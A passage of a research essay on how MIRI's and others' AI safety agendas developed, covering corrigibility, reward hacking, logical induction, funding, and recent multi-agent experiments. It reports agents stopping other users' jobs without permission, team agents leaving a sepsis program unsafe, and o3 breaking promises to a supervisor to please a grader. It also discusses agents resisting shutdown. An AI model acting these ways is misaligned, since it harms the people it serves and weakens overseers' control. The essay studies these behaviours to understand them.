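MIRI took some time to list its other research problems. In October 2013, more than two years after the strategic plan, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he still needed to describe a set of open problems "as quickly as possible", according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). The full agenda appeared in December 2014 under its first title, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. It called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and it covered six subjects.

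| Subject | Question | Does it depend on self-rewriting? |
|---|---|---|
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor cleverer than itself? | Yes, or on AIs that build other AIs |
| Logical uncertainty | How likely is a mathematical claim that an agent has not had time to check? | No |
| Decision theory | How should an agent choose when others can predict its choice? | No |
| Realistic world-models | How can an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself? | No |
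| Corrigibility | How can an agent have no reason to resist correction? | No, but rewriting makes it harder |
| Value learning | How can an agent learn what people want? | No |

Löb's theorem turned out to be useful in decision theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays. Suppose the players are two copies of a program that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will. Both cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. To see why, let φ be "both programs cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes φ true. The programs can prove this implication, written □φ → φ, so Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of φ, and they cooperate. Bárász, Christiano and others, including Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, published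 results of this kind in 2014. Their programs cooperated with suitable partners and did not let others exploit them.

An off button illustrates the problem of corrigibility. Suppose an agent expects 10 units of value if it keeps working and 4 if someone presses the button. It gains 6 by preventing the press. If its designers raise the value of being switched off to 12, it gains 2 by pressing the button itself. Armstrong proposed a correction that makes the two outcomes equally valuable, so the agent has no reason to cause or prevent the press. Soares and Fallenstein considered this only a partial solution. An agent that is indifferent to the button has no reason to keep it working, and might leave the button out when rewriting itself.

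Part of the problem of world-models is that a machine's goals may no longer fit what it has learned. For example, a designer might define diamond by the arrangement of its atoms, and the machine might then adopt a theory of physics in which nothing corresponds exactly to those atoms. In value learning, the examples always leave some questions about the goal open. A machine that has seen many pictures of happy people needs to ask whether the human-shaped things must be real people, but it should not waste people's time asking whether there must be a breeze.

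Only one of the six subjects requires a machine that rewrites itself or builds its successors, but the idea of an intelligence explosion also influenced how Soares and Fallenstein chose the other five. They expected AI to do much of the later research, citing Good for the idea, so they wanted to work on problems that people could not safely leave to a machine. An AI with poor vision could help improve computer vision, because nearly any goal gives it a reason to see better. But if an AI has reasons to deceive people, they cannot rely on it to tell them how to remove those reasons. The same reasoning applies equally if AI automates research gradually and under human supervision.

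Soares and Fallenstein also argued that theory should come before practice. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe reasoned that no machine could play chess, because a chess move does not necessarily follow from the one before. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the whole tree, but the description gives engineers an ideal for practical programs to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of an ideal intelligent agent.

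Testing alone did not reassure them. They cited a program that was evolving designs for an electronic oscillator and produced a circuit that worked as a makeshift radio, picking up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts the designers thought relevant would not have revealed this solution. The example shows a limit of theory as well as testing, because a proof about an idealised circuit would also have left out the nearby computers.

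### Karnofsky's tool

Karnofsky had questioned the need for this kind of theory before most of it existed. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the institute was not a strong choice for donors. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, added that its staff had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. An agent calculates the best action and carries it out, whereas a tool only reports it. Google Maps is a tool that scores possible routes and displays the best one. It has no reason to trick its users, who can ignore the route or ask for another. Karnofsky thought a very intelligent tool would be far safer than an agent, and might help so much with Friendly AI that it made all earlier work on the subject unnecessary.

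He also doubted that general AI would come from a program that rewrites its own code. Self-improving programs had led to few "explosions" so far, and he expected any software good enough at improving itself to already be useful as a tool. People could let a tool improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. Yudkowsky replied on the question of tools, pointing out that most software acts without asking for approval. A car corrects a skid without waiting for the driver's permission, because waiting would defeat the purpose. He also thought tools had hidden dangers. A reader of LessWrong had suggested the example of a patient who asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine predicts that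 the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease at no cost. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence as a cure, its users may be unable to check the reasoning, so they do little more than approve its decision.

Both men were partly right. Engineers have made AI far more capable mainly by training it on more data with more computing power, which supports Karnofsky's doubts about self-rewriting. But companies turned chatbots into agents as soon as they could, because customers will pay for finished work. Having a person decide whether to act on an AI's advice still helps when that person can judge the advice, but it helps much less as the advice gets harder to understand.

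Karnofsky's doubts about proof were more damaging to MIRI's programme. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who drew a comparison with cryptography, where experts often discover that a proof of security contains a mistake or uses the wrong definition of security. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked a proof that an AI was Friendly. He admitted he had no tight argument for that figure. But the risk of a wrong definition also applies to Parent and Child, because a perfect solution to the tiling problem would preserve Parent's goal through any number of rewrites, even if that goal was wrong.

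### Starting from ordinary machine learning

In June 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of safety problems that did not require a singularity at all. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" about superintelligence to discuss accidents productively. They illustrated the problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

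- *Side effects.* It knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster.
- *Reward hacking.* It earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight.* It has to decide which objects are rubbish, but it can only occasionally ask whether someone has lost a phone.
- *Safe exploration.* It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift.* It learns to clean in an office and then uses the same methods in a factory, where they are dangerous.

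"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) focused on problems that were ready for experiments. To prevent side effects, for example, designers might penalise a cleaning robot for the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's present state and its original state. But the robot would then try to stop people from changing the room too. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, though "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box.

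Designers might also penalise the robot for having too much influence. One standard measure of influence is how precisely an agent can control what happens next. By that measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes provides only one bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or not. A penalty on influence could also lead the robot to smash a vase now to remove its option of smashing it later.

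These problems would matter even if machines never became more intelligent than people, so the agenda does not depend on any definition of the singularity. It still overlaps with MIRI's. Christiano contributed to both, and Amodei and colleagues also discuss how to keep an agent from blocking its own shutdown. They expected the problems to become more important as AI improved. With their method, a remedy that works on a cleaning robot might fail on a machine clever enough to recognise a test, a weakness that Yudkowsky had worried about since 2001. But researchers could try a remedy and publish its failure, which they could not do with a theorem about an agent that nobody knew how to build.

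MIRI had moved in the same direction a month earlier, when it announced that it would spend about half its time on a second agenda, on "advanced machine learning systems". Taylor et al. (2016) set out eight research areas for this agenda, many of which already interested other machine learning researchers. According to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI retitled the 2014 agenda partly to distinguish it from the new one. The retitled version was for a 2017 anthology called *The Technological Singularity*, whose title included the word MIRI had removed from its own name.

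### Logical induction

The programme's best-known result concerns how confident to be in a conclusion without following all the reasoning, which is the question Parent could not answer. Mathematicians often have good evidence for an unproved conjecture, but standard probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty. If φ is a mathematical truth, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

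*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved, and improves those probabilities over time. The algorithm treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the algorithm's probability for the statement. Suppose the price is 50 cents for "this digit of π is a 7" on each of 1,000 digits that are too far along for anyone to calculate yet. A trader who sells one share for each digit collects $500. About 100 of the digits will be 7s, so the trader pays out about $100 and keeps about $400.

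Roughly, a set of prices is a "logical inductor" if no trading strategy that a computer can work out in a reasonable time can earn unlimited profits in the long run while risking only a limited amount. The price for each digit must therefore settle near 10 cents. The same rule prevents contradictions. If two statements that cannot both be true are priced at $1 each, a trader can sell both for $2 and pay out at most $1.

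Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones, without running into the paradoxes of self-reference. Parent needed something like this to trust Child. But the result covers later beliefs of the same algorithm, not a successor with a new design. The algorithm also forms beliefs but does not choose actions. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "ultimately impractical" because it uses computing power inefficiently and may take an enormous amount of time to reach good probabilities.

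### What the programme achieved

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Karnofsky led, reviewed five of MIRI's recent results. It consulted four technical advisers and eight outside academics, and one of its staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive, and roughly equal to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The clearest exception was a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own, a problem close to the tiling problem.

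All four advisers (Amodei, Olah, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt) also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, so they may have favoured their own approach. But the outside academics were not much more enthusiastic, and Christiano, who had worked with MIRI, tended to be the most optimistic of the four. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed without longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. That may be true, but because the prediction would hold either way, it gave donors no evidence of progress.

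The advisers agreed most strongly that the agenda was unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the leading AI systems all use deep learning, and companies do not rely on logical induction or tiling agents to make them safe. This is the main reason to think the researchers studied the wrong kind of machine. They had hoped to understand problems that almost any advanced AI would face, but a theory of ideal reasoning explains little about what a particular network has learned.

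Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth when few others did. It had considered $1.5 million a year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Its staff remained sceptical but now thought MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

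MIRI eventually lost confidence that research would be enough. In 2017 it started a new, mostly private line of research, and in late 2020 it reported that this work had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy first, public communication second and research third, because its leaders thought alignment research was moving too slowly to be ready in time. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in their 2025 book follows from these priorities, because it would postpone superintelligence while the theory needed to build it safely is unfinished.

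## Did the definitions cause the agendas? Other explanations

Over 24 years, the institute now called MIRI planned first to build a superintelligence quickly, then to finish a theory of its goals before building anything, and finally to persuade governments to postpone it. Throughout, it expected minds far more intelligent than people. A single definition was evidently compatible with very different work, but some definitions may still have narrowed the choice. The table compares the nine cases.

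| Case | Definition | Danger | Task | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine far above any human, then an intelligence explosion | Building it too late | Build it early, with neural networks | How to make it docile |
| Vinge, 1993 | Technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, in machines or people | An arms race, extinction | Amplify people | How to design a machine's motives |
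| Kurzweil, 2001–2005 | Change so fast that it seems to break history | Misuse of particular technologies | Forecast dates and prepare defences one by one | A machine's goals as a separate problem |
| Moravec and uploading, from 1988 | People become machine minds | Being left behind | Copy brains | How copies would keep human values |
| Singularity Institute, 1996–2000 | Greater-than-human intelligence exists | War with nanotechnology | Build a seed AI fast | The AI's goals |
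| Singularity Institute, 2001–2004 | The same | A superintelligence with the wrong goals | Finish the theory of goals first | Other developers, correction after takeoff |
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 | Very fast growth, shared (Hanson) or in one machine (Yudkowsky) | A single winner | Law and competition (Hanson), a theory of goals (Yudkowsky) | Measurements of self-improvement |
| Omohundro and Bostrom, 2002–2014 | An intelligence explosion that leaves one machine dominant | Permanent takeover | Limit the machine and choose its goals | Disasters people could recover from |
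| MIRI's 2014 agenda | An AI that becomes or builds a superintelligence | Flawed reasoning or goals that persist through rewriting | A mathematical theory of agents | How trained neural networks behave |

### Applying the three tests

Vinge's essay comes closest to deriving its task from its definition, because his projects matter to the singularity only if enhanced people count as part of it. MIRI's work on tiling agents also depends on the definition, since it is needed only if machines rewrite themselves or build their successors. The other five subjects on MIRI's agenda would matter even if machines did neither. Good's agenda mostly doesn't depend on his definition, because even without an intelligence explosion, his belief that a very clever machine would rescue humanity is a reason to build one. The Singularity Institute's plan of 2000 doesn't follow from its definition either, because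 its urgency came from Yudkowsky's timetable for nanotechnology.

If the definitions caused the agendas, the tasks should have changed after the definitions did, but no case clearly shows this. The institute reversed its task between 2000 and 2004 while keeping the same definition. Its official purpose also changed from building AI to developing theory. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" until 2006, and by 2010 the stated purpose began with developing "the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Both versions mention self-improvement, so a new idea of the singularity does not explain the change. Bostrom gave up the word "singularity" in 2014, but he had already written in 2003 about confining a superintelligence and choosing its goals.

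Comparing contemporaries gives mixed results. Vinge and Yudkowsky shared a definition but recommended different work. Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about both takeoff and what to do. They make a better comparison than Yudkowsky and an economist would, because both proposed ways to design an AI's goals. But they also disagreed about politics, which could explain their different recommendations.

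Even people at the same institute disagreed about the work. According to the *Timeline*, Goertzel became the institute's research director in 2007, and the institute supported the launch of his open-source AI project, OpenCog, in 2008. Four years earlier, the institute had promised not to start any dangerous project before proving that the result would be good. It could keep that promise and support OpenCog only if it thought the project was too weak to be dangerous.

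The best evidence that a belief about the singularity affected someone's work is from 2003, when Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he might treat AI as ordinary politics if it could not improve itself rapidly. But speed was not part of the institute's definition. If we counted every belief about the singularity as part of its definition, the claim that definitions caused agendas would be trivial, because what people expect obviously affects what they do.

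### Commitment and moral belief

Yudkowsky considered this question in the "Singularitarian Principles". He wrote that beliefs about the singularity should make little difference to what people do, but admitted that in practice the singularity is "a shaping dream". In his account, someone who imagines the most intelligent mind they can starts to remake themselves in its image. They label parts of their own personality "anthropomorphic" and try to remove or work around them.

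He describes an effect on character and commitment, which could explain why someone would devote a career to the singularity, but not why they would write a seed AI instead of software for chess teams.

He gave mostly moral reasons for working on the singularity. He said he was working to permanently end death, poverty, child abuse and every other evil. He also argued that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that "at least intelligence can have conscience". In the April 2001 version, he still thought it was "probably true" that a superintelligence would be extremely ethical, though he no longer knew whether this would mean being kind to people.

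Yudkowsky gave up that moral belief by late 2002, and by 2004 the institute had put goals first. His belief changed before the policy did, while the definition stayed the same, so the change in belief explains the reversal much better. The main weakness in this account is that the date he gave up the belief comes from his own memory in 2008.

Moral belief does not explain why the later research was so mathematical. Someone who thinks an AI's goals are crucial could instead run experiments, study philosophy or lobby governments.

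### What researchers could study

Researchers in 2004 had no AI system that could hold a conversation, write software or plan a project, so they could not test whether such a system shared its makers' goals. Theoretical work also needed only one person with a computer and a small income. These conditions explain much of the difference between the institute's early work and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared in 2016, after neural networks had improved greatly.

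But small experiments were possible much earlier. Soares and Fallenstein later cited a program from 2002 that evolved a makeshift radio. The institute could have studied more systems like this, but its belief in a hard takeoff made them seem less useful, because lessons from a weak program might not apply to a machine that became superintelligent within hours.

The institute did try some engineering. In July 2001 it started work on Flare, the programming language from Yudkowsky's plan, but cancelled it in 2003. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of Wikipedia's article on the institute, attributes the decision to a judgement that inventing a new language showed ignorance of the theory behind the problem. In 2011 the institute's staff similarly said that Yudkowsky had decided Flare was the wrong problem to solve. A lack of capable AI systems would not have prevented anyone from finishing a programming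 language.

Technology also doesn't explain why MIRI stayed with logic for so long. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that less than a decade ago, training a language model took only a handful of graphics chips, which a university researcher could afford. MIRI spent $2.1 million in 2017, so it could have afforded them too. It announced a second agenda, on machine learning, in 2016 but kept its older one. Its staff had spent years on the theory and still believed that almost any advanced AI would face the problems they were studying.

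### Money

In its first years the institute depended heavily on one couple, Brian and Sabine Atkins, who supported Yudkowsky's research with $24,000 a year and a free place to live. They stopped in November 2002 because of their own financial problems. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, told the Extropians that another donor had covered four months. He said that if nobody took over after that, he would live on his savings until they ran low and then look for a job, which he would consider a failure.

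This happened at about the time he decided that he was not ready to write code, but money was probably not the reason for that decision. The fellowship paid for one person, who could have spent his time on code as easily as on theory. In the same message, he also said he had already begun developing as much Friendly AI theory as possible "in advance".

Larger donors came later. A campaign in 2004 raised $35,000 in about three months, and in the winter of 2005–2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched other people's gifts up to $100,000. *SIAI* (2011), a potential donor's review of the institute's tax filings, lists $323,000 from three people in 2007:

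- $125,000 from Thiel
- $123,000 from Robert Zahra
- $75,000 from Brian Cartmell

In 2009 the institute took in $631,794 but reported the theft of $118,803. Karnofsky (2011) interviewed its staff that February and noted that it had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year. Thiel had given $250,000 of this, or 36 to 50 per cent. If he had lost interest, the institute would have had to cut its work sharply.

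ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives the figures for later years. The table shows them in millions of dollars, alongside gifts and changes at the institute.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Gifts and changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.91 | 0.64 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans start matching gifts, up to $125,000 |
| 2011 | 0.95 | 0.96 | Muehlhauser becomes director |
| 2012 | 1.63 | 1.31 | First mathematical workshop, sale of the Singularity Summit |
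| 2013 | 1.72 | 0.70 | New name |
| 2014 | 1.13 | 0.95 | Mathematical agenda |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.65 | Soares becomes director |
| 2016 | 2.36 | 1.76 | $500,000 from Open Philanthropy |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | $3.75 million over three years from Open Philanthropy, gifts from cryptocurrency investors |
| 2018 | 5.71 | 3.66 | Another cryptocurrency investor gives |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 6.05 | More from Open Philanthropy |
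| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | More gifts from cryptocurrency investors |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | Pause in public communications |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 6.88 | New leadership |
| 2024 | 1.53 | 6.51 | Policy comes first |

Money from large donors probably did not lead MIRI to adopt its mathematical agenda, because MIRI published the agenda in a year when it raised $1.1 million and received most of its money afterwards. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were also sceptical of the research it funded.

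A shortage of money does not explain the turn to policy either. At the end of 2023, just before it announced the change, MIRI had net assets of $19.7 million, enough for almost three years of spending at that year's rate. It could have continued its research if its leaders had still believed in that work.

Money mattered more for how much MIRI could do and whether it survived. Its expenses more than quadrupled between 2016 and 2020. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names or describes twelve donors who have each given at least $500,000, and five of them are cryptocurrency investors or developers, including Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. The gifts of 2017 and 2021 coincided with booms in cryptocurrency prices, which were unrelated to definitions of the singularity.

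Sometimes the ideas attracted the funding. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn, who helped create Skype, spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to their ideas. He found none and became a donor. This is the institute's own account, and it leaves out how many wealthy people heard the same ideas and were unconvinced.

### Recruitment

Atkins and Yudkowsky met on the Extropians' list, where both had taken part for several years. Without the list, the institute might never have received its first funding. The list also provided an audience that already took superhuman intelligence seriously. In *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, Yudkowsky (2002) told list members about new pages called "Why Work Toward the Singularity" and "Why Small Donations Matter".

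After 2009 many people found the institute through Yudkowsky's writing about rational thinking. The *Timeline* says that many of its Visiting Fellows first encountered it on LessWrong. At least four of its major donors in 2013 discovered it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry Potter. Some of these people probably came for advice on how to think and only later became interested in superintelligence.

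A forum like this tends to attract people who enjoy logic and programming, which may help explain why the institute chose mathematics as its method. But the problem it was trying to solve, how a program could keep rewriting itself and still hold the same overall goal, was older than the forum. Yudkowsky had written about it in 2001, eight years before he founded LessWrong. In February 2011, nearly two years before the first workshop, the staff told Karnofsky that it was one of their main questions.

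Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, became important later still. This was too late to have caused the research, but the movement helped to sustain and spread it. According to the EA Forum, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given MIRI almost $900,000 by July 2022, and Effective Altruism Funds had given more than $670,000. Together with Open Philanthropy's $14.7 million, these contributions made up about 30 per cent of MIRI's revenue from 2016 to 2022.

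### Politics and ways of knowing

Taillandier looks for the causes in political thought, interpreting texts in relation to the politics and debates of their time. The three pictures of a posthuman future are called "Promethean" (free individuals), "spontaneous" (markets) and "scalar" (adding up interests). Taillandier argues that all three are attempts to imagine unprecedented change within the liberalism that emerged after the Second World War.

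If this is right, a person's politics could influence both their picture of the singularity and choice of work. Hanson's confidence in law and competition fits the market picture, and Yudkowsky's 2004 plan to calculate what humanity would want resembles adding up interests. But these similarities are weak evidence that politics shaped their work, since Hanson's training as an economist would explain his proposals equally well.

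Yudkowsky's account of his own background gives this explanation some support. He wrote that the Singularitarian movement grew out of libertarian science fiction and, later, "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", whose supporters want markets to replace the state. He said that people with this background felt very strongly about attempts to suppress technology. This may be why he opposed banning or regulating nanotechnology, even though he expected it to cause a worldwide war.

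He also argued that a ban in democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists, and that regulation of nanotechnology would probably spread to AI. He added that supporters of different technologies would waste their efforts fighting one another, since some people feared AI but had high hopes for nanotechnology. These arguments do not depend on libertarian politics, but someone with different politics might have looked harder for a form of regulation that avoided these problems.

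Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, study how the later AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas. An "epistemic culture" is the set of habits and institutions through which a group decides what it knows. They trace the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and then examine four ways in which the community develops and passes on these ideas:

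- career advice and online forums
- forecasts about AI
- research papers
- prize competitions

Princeton CITP's description of a talk by Shazeda Ahmed says that this culture "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". For example, someone who reads on a forum that AI might kill everyone may also find career advice there on how to prevent it, and a prize for doing so. This helps explain how an early assumption could outlast the circumstances in which people first made it. It explains less about the assumption's origin, since most of these institutions are newer than the cases in the first table.

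Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth but did not examine parallel communities as closely. Cancer researchers also combine moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and they too have conferences, career advice and prizes. Showing that the AI safety community is unusually likely to confirm its own beliefs would require comparing it with other fields. Transformer identifies a more specific risk, that researchers who worried about AI may have lost some of academia's strengths by working outside universities, even though they avoided some of its problems.

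### Gebru and Torres on ancestry

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a stronger claim about origins in a 2024 paper, which DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, introduces on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a very wide range of tasks. They argue that the moral outlook behind much of this effort descends from eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children.

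Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL, and trace the history of these movements and their members. One link between transhumanism and eugenics is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

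Some early writing on the intelligence explosion supports a connection, such as Good's 1962 remark about "specially bred men and women". But Good offered this as an alternative in case machines reached a limit, and his argument that machines could design better machines does not rely on it.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It does little to explain the differences between the nine cases. It would cover Kurzweil, Yudkowsky in 1996, when he wanted superintelligence as fast as possible, and Yudkowsky in 2025, when he wanted a treaty against it. A shared ancestry could explain why they all took superhuman intelligence seriously, but not why they wanted opposite things.

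Globaia, which summarises the paper for a general audience, notes that not everyone associated with these movements holds all of the views. It also says that the paper is about the ideologies driving the race to build general AI, and that many people who work on AI are unaware of their own connection to these ideologies. This answers the objection that most engineers have never heard of Extropianism, but it makes the claim harder to test, because we would need some other way to show that an ideology influences people who do not know about it.

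Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the history, they have not shown that the fears about AI are mistaken. A machine with badly chosen goals would be just as dangerous no matter who first warned about it. Yudkowsky made a similar point about his own movement when he wrote that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument".

Knowing where an idea came from can still help us judge how much its popularity counts as evidence. If a hundred researchers learned from the same forum that takeoff will be fast, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had each reached that conclusion independently. The history of an idea can also show whose interests its supporters overlooked, which matters when they propose to decide what a superintelligence should value.

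## Early assumptions that still direct research

Five assumptions from the early work on Friendly AI and superintelligence still affect what people study: that the danger comes from one system, that designers specify a machine's goals as a separate part, that the first attempt decides everything, that technical work comes before institutions, and that people will oversee AI without changing themselves. Any of these may still be right, but an assumption becomes a bias when it directs more effort than current evidence supports.

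### One dangerous system

Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote mostly about a single machine that outpaces every rival. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (April 2025), cites Bostrom as an example of a wider tendency to treat AI as something like a separate species. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues had already objected in *How AI Fails Us* (2021) that the dominant vision of AI treats intelligence as autonomous rather than social.

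The early assumption of a single AI still shapes how companies test their models. They train a language model to behave well as one agent serving one user, and they mostly test it in that setting too. But people now also run agents in teams, and a model that behaves well alone may not behave well in a group.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100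 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five of Anthropic's Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's detection rate for sepsis cases was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With the two least capable models, it was only one and five points lower. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot infer how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its results on a different task.

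To find the cause, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage was about 24 points. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, it fell to about four points and was no longer statistically significant. Agents in teams tended to finish their own part and leave the safety of the whole program to someone else.

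This explanation fits the sepsis results well but the news results less well, because there the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements, though it had to support each one with a quotation. The two goals conflicted, so a team that missed more cases also spent less. The experiment shows that teams made a different trade-off from single agents, which is worse if the single agent's choice was right.

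Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give one programmer authority over the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements. This brought the teams close to the single agent's results in most cases.

The agents in that study shared an employer, but in *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and made the users compete for a shared resource. They tested five models in 77 scenarios, normally running each arrangement 20 times per scenario, and compared the separate agents with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table shows results for two Claude models as percentages of the best possible result. For the clinic, it shows the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also finding a new appointment for the patient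 they displaced.

| Shared resource | Model | Separate agents | One coordinator | Separate agents with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 30% | 64% | Above the coordinator in groups of 4 and 8 |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% | Above the coordinator in groups of 4 and 8 |
| Clinic calendar | Opus 5 | 71% | 84% | 95% |
| Clinic calendar | Sonnet 5 | 65% | 74% | 92% |
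| Software release | Opus 5 | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Software release | Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% | 97% |

In the computing task, many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents took some action in groups of four, but only 10 per cent did in groups of sixteen. Agents using OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so anyone judging by the group's total output would have counted it as an improvement.

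More communication was not always better. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message one another succeeded in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent for those that could. The remedies that worked were specific to each setting, such as a lead agent that ranked jobs by value or a rule against sending urgent patients elsewhere.

Identical agents can also fail because they think alike. Suppose two agents must each choose one of two servers, and each server can handle only one job. The agents always collide if they follow the same coin toss, but only half the time if each tosses its own coin. Testing one agent alone would not reveal this difference, because it would choose each server half the time in both cases. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a similar effect in groups of nine. Groups wasted less capacity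 when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one, although both conditions used the same set of numbers.

Testing agents only one at a time is therefore a bias when people will use them in groups. Research on single models is still necessary, because every copy of a model would share any flaw in its aims. The results also only partly support Hanson. He was right that rules among many machines would matter, but having many machines did not by itself produce good rules, and in these experiments people had to supply them.

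### Goals that designers specify

In 2003, Bostrom recommended giving AI a single top goal. Companies do not do this with their language models, but they keep part of the idea by writing documents that describe how the models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution. A company uses such a document to decide what to aim for in training, but the model will not necessarily adopt those aims.

One reason early assumptions still direct research is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

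Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model seeks reward or follows its developers' wishes by changing what it believes. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task. A model that cares only about its developers' wishes should follow the leaders, while a "reward-seeking" model should follow the grader.

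The researchers could more easily have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but the models might then have recognised the test and acted accordingly. They used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run and ran each condition about 300 times.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
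|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

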